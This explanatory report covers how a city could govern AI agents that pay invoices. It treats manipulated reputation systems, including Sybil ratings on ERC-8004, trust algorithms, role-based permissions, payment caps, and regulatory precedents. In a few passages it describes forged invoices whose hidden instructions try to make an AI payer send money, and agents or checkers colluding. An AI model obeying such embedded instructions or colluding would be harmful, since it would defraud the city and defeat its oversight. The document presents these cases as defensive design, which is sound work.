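An agent's competitors and its own operator can rate it under false names if anyone may submit a rating, and an operator that chooses the raters will choose satisfied ones. The safest rule is to accept a rating only from someone who took part in a transaction that the city can confirm. For vendors this is easy, because the city can send one rating form for each invoice in its payment log. To rate the agent, a neighbouring town would have to show its contract with the supplier.

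Ratings from genuine customers can still mislead, because many customers never leave one and disappointed customers may be more likely to stay silent. Dellarocas and Wood (*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, 2008) studied how often one or both sides of an eBay sale left no rating. They estimated that only about four in five buyers were satisfied, although around 99% of ratings were positive.

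Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), therefore divided a seller's positive ratings by all its transactions, not just the rated ones. Suppose two agents have each settled 1,000 invoices. One has 297 positive ratings and 3 negative, and the other has 594 positive and 6 negative. Both have 99% positive ratings, but the first received positive ratings on 30% of its invoices and the second on 59%. If they serve similar vendors, the second is probably better. The city could find out more by phoning fifty randomly chosen vendors and calling back until nearly all of them have answered.

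### Retaliation, collusion and inflation

A vendor may also keep quiet because it fears that the agent will pay its next invoice late. eBay had this problem when buyers and sellers rated each other, since a buyer who complained could expect a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

When both sides rate each other, the platform can hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or a deadline has passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz tested this in a large experiment on Airbnb. Hiding the reviews led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings, but it didn't noticeably help weed out bad listings. The city could protect vendors by showing suppliers only monthly totals, though a supplier with only four vendors could still guess who complained.

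Collusion inflates ratings. A supplier might offer vendors faster payment in return for top marks, or two suppliers that buy from each other might trade praise. Proof of a transaction doesn't expose either scheme, because the transactions are real. The city can look for groups whose members rate each other far more highly than outsiders rate them, and then audit their work.

Ratings can lose their meaning even if nobody cheats. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The average public rating rose from about 3.7 stars out of 5 in 2007 to about 4.8 in 2016. Employers' private ratings, which freelancers could not see, did not show the same rise, which suggests that better work explains at most part of it. When the platform began to show summaries of the private ratings to other employers, those ratings began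 to rise too.

Filippas and his co-authors explain this rise in ratings by the harm a rating can do. If the average is 3.7 stars, an employer can give a decent freelancer 4 stars without hurting anyone. If the average is 4.8, the same 4 stars could lose the freelancer work, so a considerate employer gives 5 and pushes the average up further. The city can slow this down by asking vendors for facts, such as whether the payment was correct and what day it arrived. It should also compare an agent's ratings only with others from the same months, because 4.5 stars may have been excellent one year and poor a few years later.

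### Combining the scores

Suppose five towns rate an agent 88, 90, 90, 92 and 95 out of 100. The mean is 91 and the median, or middle value, is 90. If a competitor then adds a rating of 0, the mean falls to about 76, but the median stays at 90. If the system accepts any number and the competitor enters −10,000 instead, the mean falls to about −1,591, and the median is still 90.

The competitor would need more false ratings than there are honest ones to control the median. But rare failures don't show up in a median. An agent that satisfies 95 towns and robs five has an excellent median, so the city should count reports of serious misconduct separately and investigate each one.

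Another approach is to give more weight to raters with a good standing of their own. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Each participant subtracts its bad dealings with every other participant from its good ones, counts negative results as zero, and divides by the total so that its trust adds up to 1. If *cⱼᵢ* is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *i*, then *i*'s standing is

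*tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + …) + a × pᵢ*.

Here *pᵢ* is the share of starting trust that the designer gives to *i*, and *a* is the weight of that starting trust. A computer repeats the calculation until the standings stop changing.

In an illustrative case, the city gives all the starting trust to itself, with *a* = 0.2. It places 75% of its own trust in Northtown and 25% in Westtown. Northtown divides its trust equally between the city and Westtown, and Westtown trusts only the city. The standings settle at 0.49 for the city, 0.29 for Northtown and 0.22 for Westtown. Now suppose Northtown rates a new agent 60 and Westtown rates it 90. The weighted score is

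*(0.29 × 60 + 0.22 × 90) ÷ (0.29 + 0.22) ≈ 73*.

If the supplier invents 100 towns that each rate its agent 100, the plain mean rises from 75 to 99.5. The weighted score stays at 73 because no real town trusts the invented ones, so their standing is zero.

The protection weakens if the supplier fools even one real town. Suppose Westtown shifts a tenth of its trust from the city to the invented towns, which trust only each other. Their combined standing rises to 0.08 and the agent's score to about 77. The result is the same whether there are ten invented towns or ten thousand, so the city should pay most attention to the links between real participants and unknown ones.

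In simulations by Kamvar and his co-authors, the method greatly reduced the number of fake files that users downloaded, even when malicious participants cooperated. But it assumes that whoever provides good service also gives honest ratings. A supplier could settle invoices perfectly and use the standing it earned to give its rivals false bad ratings. The city can avoid this by keeping a separate score for how often each rater's reports agree with later audits.

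### Privacy and the right to reply

Published ratings help other buyers and give operators a reason to care about their ratings, but they can expose the raters. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that on ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering and rating AI agents, anyone can list every rating a given client has left for an agent and infer the client's trading patterns. Hiding the raters would solve that problem but make fake raters much harder to detect. The city can compromise by verifying each rater's identity itself and publishing only the results.

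A rated supplier also needs a way to challenge false claims. To answer a complaint about late payment, the supplier has to know which invoice it concerns, but the invoice would identify the vendor who complained. An auditor could compare the complaint with the payment log and tell the supplier only the outcome, unless settling the dispute requires facts that only the supplier can provide. The city should mark the rating as disputed during the audit, remove the rating if it conflicts with the log, and keep a record of who submitted it. The city should not remove a rating merely because the supplier disagrees with an opinion.

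The rules for disputes should exist before the first dispute. An Internet draft hosted by the IETF, an Internet standards body, requires the authorization for an AI agent's action to specify in advance which forum will hear a challenge to that action, by what procedure and within what time. A rating system could do the same, so that neither side can pick a friendly judge once a dispute has begun.

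### How ERC-8004 works

According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025. It defines three registries that keep short entries on a blockchain, with longer documents stored elsewhere.

| Registry | Stored on the blockchain | Kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner, a payment address and a link | A file that describes the agent and its services |
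| Reputation | A score, up to two labels for what it measures, and whether the rater has withdrawn it | An optional file, which may include proof of payment |
| Validation | Requests to check an agent's work, and the checkers' answers | The evidence behind each answer |

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site still required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped both rules. An agent can therefore no longer block critics from rating it by refusing to authorise them, but strangers can rate it too, and the score can be almost any number.

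The agent's owner and authorised operators are still not allowed to rate it, but they can easily evade this rule by opening another digital wallet. Only the rater can withdraw a false rating, although anyone can attach a reply. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* also objected that the standard does not record which language model an agent uses. Configuration binding would fill this gap.

### What the ratings on three blockchains contained

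Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch on each blockchain to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description and at least one declared service. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

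Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing the source of each reviewer's funds. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so they identified the wallet that first sent currency to each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funds traced back to the same source, and they linked groups on different blockchains if the same wallet had funded both.

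| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

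The method can wrongly link unrelated people who first funded their wallets from the same exchange, and it can miss a careful attacker who funds each wallet from a different source. The percentages therefore show how many reviewers share a source of funds, and some of those reviewers may be honest.

However, the behaviour of the largest groups leaves little doubt that they were coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote about three quarters of all the ratings. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets did nothing afterwards. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found a similar concentration without tracing any funds. Among the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, a single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings.

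The flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues measured this by comparing scores with and without the flagged ratings, for agents that had both flagged and unflagged ones.

Honest ratings would also have been hard to combine, because reviewers used the score field for different things. On Base, 730 of the 764 scores above 100 were revenue figures. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The standard's summary function takes a plain mean of whichever ratings the caller selects. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero.

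Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one. To raise the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker needs

*k = n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)*

perfect scores, rounded up. For labels that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, one more perfect score was enough to lift the median agent to 90. On Base, that would cost about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times as much.

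Xiong and colleagues do not establish whether anyone lost money because of false ratings, and leave that question for future work. But a city that used these scores to choose an invoice agent would be relying mostly on ratings produced by a few operators. It would do better to treat the registry as a list of possible references and contact any reviewers it can identify.

### Repairing the ratings

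Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from reviewers who can show a real payment or a completed task. They found no such evidence for 98.7% to 100% of the ratings, depending on the blockchain. Asking reviewers to declare a payment isn't enough, because nobody checks what they write. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

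Checking the payments would be difficult. In 668 of 669 ratings on Base that cited a particular kind of payment, the money had gone to one shared holding account, and the payment did not show which agent had earned it. A supplier can also pay itself. For example, if a marketplace charged 5% commission, a sham purchase of €100 would cost the supplier only €5, because the other €95 would come back. Verified payments make false ratings more expensive, especially if a rating's weight depends on the amount paid, but they don't stop a supplier that expects to gain more than the commission.

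A limit on the number of ratings per reviewer would have stopped the Base reviewer who rated one agent 1,181 times, but not the 80 wallets that each rated ten agents only once. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting ratings per funder or per verified person instead. This should work better, though it would give attackers a reason to hide their funding.

Requiring many ratings is a weak defence when ratings are so cheap. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's scores from several blockchains, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only to an agent with at least 1,024. At the median cost on Base, a supplier could buy 1,024 ratings for less than $3. Xiong and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains, and they warn that combining scores too early would spread manipulation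 from the weakest blockchain to the others.

Separate scores for each kind of work would at least stop buyers from averaging revenue with quality. Quicknode's ERC-8004 explorer (2026) already counts only scores between 0 and 100 with suitable labels. This removes the revenue figures, but a 4 out of 5 still looks like a 4 out of 100. To prevent agents and checkers from colluding, Chishti and colleagues, who propose separate reputation cards, would also assign checkers at random and have others repeat important checks.

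Independent validation replaces customers' opinions with a check of the work itself. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026) describes a system in which anyone can request a check of an agent, but the requester also chooses the checker. An operator could therefore keep hiring the most lenient one. The city should choose and pay the auditor itself, and pick the invoices to audit at random.

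### Limiting the money a score can unlock

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) accept that false ratings will continue and try to limit how much money those ratings can put at risk. In their system, each link between two participants has a capacity, the amount of money that one would trust the other with. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of links with enough unused capacity. Suppose the city trusts Northtown with €5,000 and Northtown trusts a supplier with €2,000. If there are no other links, the city can pay that supplier at most €2,000.

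A payment reserves capacity along the chain until the buyer reports on the service. A good report releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer doesn't report by the deadline, the system releases the capacity without adding a link.

The supplier could now invent 10,000 customers that trust it with millions, but the city's money would still have to cross the €2,000 link from Northtown. In general, honest participants cannot have more at risk at any moment than the total capacity of their links to dishonest ones. This is the same weak point as in the EigenTrust example, except that AgentValve expresses it in money.

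Dishonest buyers could file false bad reports, which destroy links between honest participants. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping each chain at *H* links, so that attackers can destroy at most *H* − 1 euros of honest capacity for every euro they have paid to honest sellers. New sellers can buy a starting capacity for a non-refundable fee of the same amount, a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

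AgentValve is the only one of these repairs whose designers report tests. They ran a prototype on a local copy of an Ethereum-style blockchain, using several artificial networks and a network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transactions. They added as many as 10,000 false identities. The money at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities under two simpler rules, one that counted good reports and one that totaled their value, but it did not grow under AgentValve. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at recent prices.

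The safety came with many failed payments. On the network built from real transactions, 44% of the sampled payments had no route with enough capacity, and even the loosest limits that Zhang and colleagues tried let through only half of payments. Nearly all payments succeeded on larger, denser artificial networks when the system allowed long chains and at least two routes per payment. A young market might therefore reject many honest suppliers.

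The system also relies on some honest participants to provide the first links. It limits how much can be lost at any one time, but not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and the supplier can cheat again. A patient supplier can also raise its own limit. After ten honest jobs worth €1,000 each, all with good reports, it would have a direct link worth €10,000, and the buyer could lose all of it on the eleventh job.

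## Designing roles and the conditions for holding them

In AgentValve, a supplier can raise its own limit by completing small jobs, because the limit adjusts automatically to its record. A city that governs agents through roles writes down each role's powers, duties, limits and supervisor before anyone acts, so even an agent with an excellent score gets no more power than its role allows.

Roles also let the city trust newcomers a little. A new supplier has no useful score yet, but it may have a licence and a deposit, and the city can give it a supervisor and a limit low enough that its mistakes do little damage. Similarly, patients let a nurse they have never met take their blood because the hospital has checked her qualifications and decided which procedures she may carry out alone.

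### Users, roles and permissions

Under the formal model of role-based access control in computer security, users get permissions only through their roles. NIST, the American standards institute, traces this model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, build the idea from users, roles, permissions and sessions. One list, *UA*, pairs users with roles. Another, *PA*, pairs permissions with roles. A session is a stretch of work in which one user switches on some of the roles that *UA* gives them. During session *s*, the user can exercise

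*every permission p for which (p, r) is in PA, for some role r that is active in s*.

Suppose 40 clerks and AI agents all need the same 25 permissions (illustrative figures). Without roles, the city has to maintain 1,000 separate grants, but a single shared role reduces this to 65 entries: 40 role assignments and 25 permissions. When an agent leaves, an administrator deletes one entry. The role also makes it easy to see who can do what, which matters more to an auditor than the reduced data entry.

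A user in the 1996 model is normally a human, though Sandhu and colleagues say the concept can extend to autonomous agents. Sessions are especially useful for such agents. An AI agent that opens invoices with only its "reader" role active can't pay anyone, even if a forged invoice contains instructions to do so. Those instructions may still influence the agent later, when its "payer" role is active, so the city should pass on only the extracted amounts and references.

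The model also allows constraints. One kind enforces separation of duties by making two roles mutually exclusive, so that no user may hold both. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchasing manager and an accounts payable manager, since one person with both jobs could order fictitious goods and pay for them. They recommend a matching constraint on permissions, so that an administrator can't mistakenly give both roles the power to issue cheques. Other constraints limit how many people hold a role, or require someone to hold a junior role before a senior one.

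Hierarchies can undo this work because a senior role usually inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If the finance director's role sits above those of both the payer and the clerk who edits vendors' bank details, the director can do both jobs. The city can avoid this by keeping the dangerous permissions in private roles, whose permissions senior roles don't inherit.

Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation also fails if one person has two user accounts. Their model doesn't control the sequence of steps, such as approving an order before paying for it. It also leaves out duties, which they thought needed more research, so access control can stop a payer from editing bank details but can't make it report suspected fraud. The city has to put that duty in the contract and check that the agent performs it.

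### Expectations that come with a position

An agent can also rely on a partner's role when it lacks experience of that partner. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt describe FIRE, which helps software agents choose whom to deal with. It combines an agent's own experience of a partner, reports from witnesses, references the partner supplies, and "role-based trust", which is what the agent expects from anyone in the partner's position.

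The agent's owner writes those expectations as rules. Each rule gives an expected performance *v*, from −1 to +1, and a weight *e*, from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, an ordinary seller gets *v* = −0.2 and *e* = 0.3, so the buyer expects slightly worse quality than agreed but holds this belief weakly. A government seller gets *v* = 0 and *e* = 0.9, so the buyer is nearly sure of getting what was agreed. If several rules apply, role-based trust is their weighted average:

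*T = (e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + …) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + …)*.

A seller who matched both rules would score −0.06 ÷ 1.2, or −0.05.

FIRE then averages the four sources, weighting each by its importance multiplied by its reliability. In their experiments, Huynh and colleagues set importance at 4 for roles, 2 for direct experience, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. Direct experience becomes more reliable as ratings accumulate, up to a maximum of ten ratings, and less reliable if the ratings vary.

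Suppose the city writes a rule that gives licensed payment firms *v* = 0.4 with *e* = 0.5 (illustrative values). A licensed newcomer starts with a score of 0.4. It then performs terribly and gets ten ratings of −1. Roles and direct experience now each have a weight of 2, so the score is (2 × 0.4 − 2 × 1) ÷ 4, or −0.3. Another thousand failures would leave the score there, because the reliability of direct experience stops rising at ten ratings and the licence keeps half the weight.

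In the Beta system, by contrast, a prior has less influence as the record grows. If the licence counts as 98 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures, and the firm then gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, the estimated error rate is 52 ÷ 1,100, or 4.7%, close to the 5% observed. The city should treat a role as a starting estimate that the holder's own record gradually replaces.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, where each transaction was worth between −10 and 10 points to the customer. Customers that used FIRE gained about 7 points per transaction when the market was stable and about 5 when it kept changing, while customers that chose at random gained about 0. The researchers left role-based trust out of their tests of individual components because it depends so heavily on the setting, so the results don't show that rules about roles helped. Another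 limitation is that every simulated agent reported honestly.

### Listing powers and splitting them

To design a role, the city should start with what the agent's credentials would let it do, which may be far more than the contract mentions. A login for the accounting system might also let it delete records. Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting permissions for particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, instead of access to a whole tool.

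The next step is to ask, for every pair of powers, what a dishonest or confused holder could do with both. Twelve powers make 66 pairs, which a finance officer and an auditor can go through in an afternoon. The result for the city might look like this (illustrative):

| Role | Powers | Limits and duties | Cannot also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Open invoices and extract the details | Cannot pay; must flag instructions hidden in documents | Auditor |
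| Payer | Pay vendors on the approved list | Cap on each payment; must report suspected fraud | Vendor clerk, auditor |
| Vendor clerk | Add vendors and change bank details | Must confirm changes through a known phone number | Payer, auditor |
| Auditor | Read all logs and recheck payments | Cannot pay or edit; must report to the finance director | Any of the others |

Two AI agents in mutually exclusive roles can still fail together. If the payer and a second approver each miss one forged invoice in 100, and their misses are independent, one forgery in 10,000 gets past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same forgeries, it could be as many as one in 100. If the same supplier operates both, a dishonest supplier controls both decisions. The city should therefore bar any one operator, as well as any one agent, from holding both roles, and use a different model or a person for the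 second approval of large payments.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) takes the separation of roles much further. It proposes an economy in which AI agents with many different owners write the rules for their joint work as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Ordinary software carries out those contracts, and humans judge disputes and punish the owners of agents that misbehave. The agents decide what work to do, but they can't change how the system calculates their reputations.

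Four "clerk" agents hold fixed roles. A registrar ties each agent to its owner, a speaker runs debates, a regulator supplies evidence, and a codifier turns decisions into contracts. None of them may vote, make rules or hold a stake. A panel of human judges needs at least five members, no judge may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type, and anyone linked to a participating agent is excluded.

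These ideas remain largely untested. Ruan and Zhang have run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts. They registered their predictions in advance, including that agents would complete more than 80% of project milestones under the full system and fewer than 40% without governance. The main experiments, which start with 200 agents, were still in progress when the paper appeared. The analysis also makes the large assumption that the four clerks are trustworthy. A codifier that altered a contract after the vote could defeat much of the separation, although the design includes an automatic check for mismatches.

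A city could still borrow the rule that agents don't set the terms of their own evaluation. If the payer's supplier also chose which invoices the auditors sampled, the payer's record would mean little.

### What to ask of a newcomer

Once the powers are clear, the city can decide what evidence each role requires. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft for an Internet protocol, sorts agents into three tiers by how well their identity has been verified. An agent reaches Tier 1 if, for example, its operator proves control of the Internet domain it claims. Tier 2 agents merely assert that they belong to an organisation, and Tier 3 agents may run only in test environments.

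Hood keeps these tiers separate from its behaviour score, which runs from 0 to 1. A Tier 2 agent with an excellent score still can't carry out financial transactions, and without an additional certificate it can do little more than query documents and knowledge bases. The separation is sensible, because however well an agent has behaved, the city has nobody to sue if the name behind it is unverified. But a supplier can prove that it owns a web address without showing that its agent can read an invoice.

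For the payer, the city might require a registered company, a named manager who answers for the agent, a deposit, and a test on 500 old invoices with known answers. It could require less for the reader, which can't move money. The city should drop any requirement, such as a certificate, if nobody can name a failure it protects against.

### How large a payment the record supports

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which low-trust agents face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with strong reputations work with minimal intervention. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but would get access for high-stakes tasks only when needed and only until the task ends, sometimes with a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of a task could pass on only the permissions that part requires. They have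 not tested these proposals or said how large the caps should be.

The rule of three gives the city a way to set one. Suppose the city accepts an expected loss of €1 per payment from errors that lose the whole sum (all figures here are illustrative). After *n* checked payments without such an error, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. A payment of *x* euros then carries an expected loss of at most about 3*x* ÷ *n*, which stays within €1 as long as

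*x ≤ n ÷ 3*.

The cap is €100 after 300 clean payments and €1,000 after 3,000. One serious error among the 3,000 would cut the cap to about €630.

This covers mistakes but not theft, because a supplier that is waiting for a good opportunity also has a clean record. For theft, the city needs the honesty condition. In the earlier example of a supplier that could easily return under a new name, it gave a limit of €290 without a stake and €1,290 with one. The cap should be the lower of the limits for mistakes and for theft:

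| Clean payments checked | Limit from the record | Cap without a stake | Cap with a €1,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 870 | €290 | €290 | €290 |
| 3,000 | €1,000 | €290 | €1,000 |
| 6,000 | €2,000 | €290 | €1,290 |

Without a stake, the supplier cannot justify a higher cap after its 870th clean payment. If it posts one, its record remains the tighter limit on the cap until about 3,870 payments. The city would need 6,000 clean payments and a stake of at least €1,710 to give the payer a cap of €2,000.

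The calculation assumes that only one payment is at risk at a time. If the agent makes 44 payments a day and the city discovers thefts the next morning, the supplier could take all 44, and a total limit of €290 would leave less than €7 for each. Under separation of duties, the agent can't add vendors or change bank details, so it can send money only to accounts the city has already approved. This makes theft difficult unless the supplier has an accomplice among the vendors. The city could then apply the limit only to payments to newly approved accounts. If there are two of these a day, each could be up to €145.

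It also assumes that an agent's performance on small payments predicts its performance on large ones. A record of handling €80 stationery invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a €900 building invoice with three part-deliveries. When the city raises the cap from €100 to €290, it should check every payment above €100 for a while, because the record contains none.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the city notices everything that goes wrong. If its checks catch 90% of errors, 3,000 checked payments count as about 2,700 and support a cap of €900. The limit for theft also falls if the city misses some thefts.

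### The supervisor and the review date

Every role needs a supervisor with enough time to review the agent's work and enough authority to stop it. Suppose the three agents refer 3% of the city's 4,000 monthly invoices to a clerk, and each takes 15 minutes to review. The reviews would take 30 hours a month, which one clerk can manage alongside other duties. At 15%, they would take 150 hours, and the clerk would probably start approving invoices without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues draw on research into the "span of control", or how many subordinates one manager can oversee, and say that designers still need to establish how many AI agents a person can supervise reliably.

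An agent may comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule. For example, an agent that pays a city's invoices might settle one that is within every limit, even though it arrived on a Sunday night from a vendor that had never billed the city before and was for cleaning an office that closed in May. The role should include a duty to query such requests, and the supervisor should sometimes plant one to see whether the agent queries it.

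What a supervisor can do about an agent depends on who controls it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. The city's system is the second type. The city can cut off a supplier's access to the payment system at once, but it can't rewrite the agent's instructions. If the agent needs repair, the city depends on its contract and on the supplier's named manager.

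The role should also end on a fixed date unless the city renews it. Otherwise someone has to argue for ending it, and busy people rarely do. It makes sense to set the date for when there will be enough new evidence to change the decision. An agent that has made 300 clean payments and handles 1,300 a month, all of them checked, could reach 870 clean payments within two weeks, so an early review would be useful. After that, a yearly review may be enough, with an extra one whenever the supplier changes the model.

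### Approved managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime applies most of these steps to people. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

Before they start, candidates for the most senior posts need approval from a regulator, either the Financial Conduct Authority or, for many posts at banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Each application includes a statement of what the person will be responsible for. If the firm later breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

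Firms themselves certify a larger group of employees whose work could do significant harm, and must reassess each one at least once a year. They must also obtain references covering the past six years, and a former employer that later discovers serious misconduct must correct the reference it gave. This makes it harder to escape a bad record by changing jobs.

A case at the bank TSB closely resembles the city's position. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built and run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. Although the technical failures happened at the sister company, overseeing that supplier was part of his role. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised it properly, including checking that it was ready.

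Evidence of the regime's overall effect is weaker. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own supervisor, and the evaluation had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the regime.

The government also came to think that it cost too much. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed reforms intended to halve the burden. The Treasury wanted to cut the number of posts that need prior approval and to replace the statutory certification rules with more flexible ones written by the regulators. The regulators proposed to relax the rule that a temporary replacement could serve for only 12 weeks without approval. The firm would only have to apply within the 12 weeks, and the replacement could continue while the regulator decided. The city could do the same for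 a supplier that steps in during an emergency, but with a lower cap until the checks are complete.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California gives driverless-car companies permission to operate one stage at a time. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Permits can limit exposure to risk. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, its cars could carry paying passengers only at night, in part of the city, at up to 30 miles an hour.

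In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but left its permit for testing with safety drivers in place, so Cruise returned to the first stage.

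The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

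A record of ordinary driving provides little evidence about rare events like this accident. The failure to report it clearly was a separate and arguably more damaging problem, because a permit system relies on the company for much of its evidence. The city should make prompt and complete reporting a condition of every role, and treat a breach as serious even if the underlying error was small.

In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, a car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate as high as 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 in the comparison with Waymo. The requirement can screen out very poor systems, but regulators need other evidence to show that a car is safe.

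The draft would also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speed, area or operating conditions without suspending its permit. Since July 2026, a separate law has let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket, so a violation could easily be missing from the company's official record.

### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

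AI developers have also begun to assign roles to their customers. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. The two groups may type nearly identical requests, so checking the request alone often isn't enough to tell them apart.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified users do security work with its models with fewer refusals. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for access for whole teams. Verified users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

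These programmes admit users mostly on evidence of who they are and why they need access. This has some value, because a verified customer has a reputation to lose and can expect an investigation after misuse. But criminals can steal a verified account, and an employee of a respectable company can misuse a legitimate one. Both programmes were new, so their launch announcements could not show how well vetting keeps attackers out.

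Exposure is also harder to cap than for payments. The city can limit a payment to €290, but a single serious flaw in a widely used program could affect millions of computers, and whoever finds it can copy it for free. A developer can limit how many requests a user makes, log the sessions and restrict testing to systems the user has proved it owns. The ownership requirement is probably the most useful of these limits, because it confines the user to particular targets, just as an approved vendor list confines the payer to particular accounts.

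### Incumbents, box-ticking and good titles

Roles can protect established suppliers from competition. In the city's scheme, a newcomer needs 3,000 payments checked and found clean to earn a cap of €1,000. An agent that handles 1,300 payments a month would take under two and a half months if auditors check every payment, but almost four years if they check only 5%. Incumbents that already have the cap would face little new competition in the meantime. The city can check all of a newcomer's payments at the start, which at €5 a check would cost €15,000 for the full 3,000. Charging the newcomer would keep out small firms, so the city may do better to pay for the checks itself in order to have more suppliers to choose from. Project Glasswing raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the volunteers who maintain a small but important program may need a powerful model as much as a large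 company does and find it harder to get one.

Formal requirements also reward candidates who are good at meeting them. A supplier may produce a flawless policy on fraud that none of its engineers has read. Annual certification can become a signature on last year's form. If every candidate passes every year, the check may be having no effect, or it may be discouraging bad candidates from applying. The city can find out which by occasionally submitting a test case that should fail. It should also favour evidence that is hard to produce without the underlying ability, such as results on invoices the supplier has never seen.

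A respectable title can also lead people to trust a bad holder. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, whom the regulators had approved, tried to identify a whistleblower. They fined him £642,430 two years later. Approval shows that a candidate passed the checks on a certain day, but people tend to go on trusting the title long afterwards, and software using FIRE's fixed weights would do the same.

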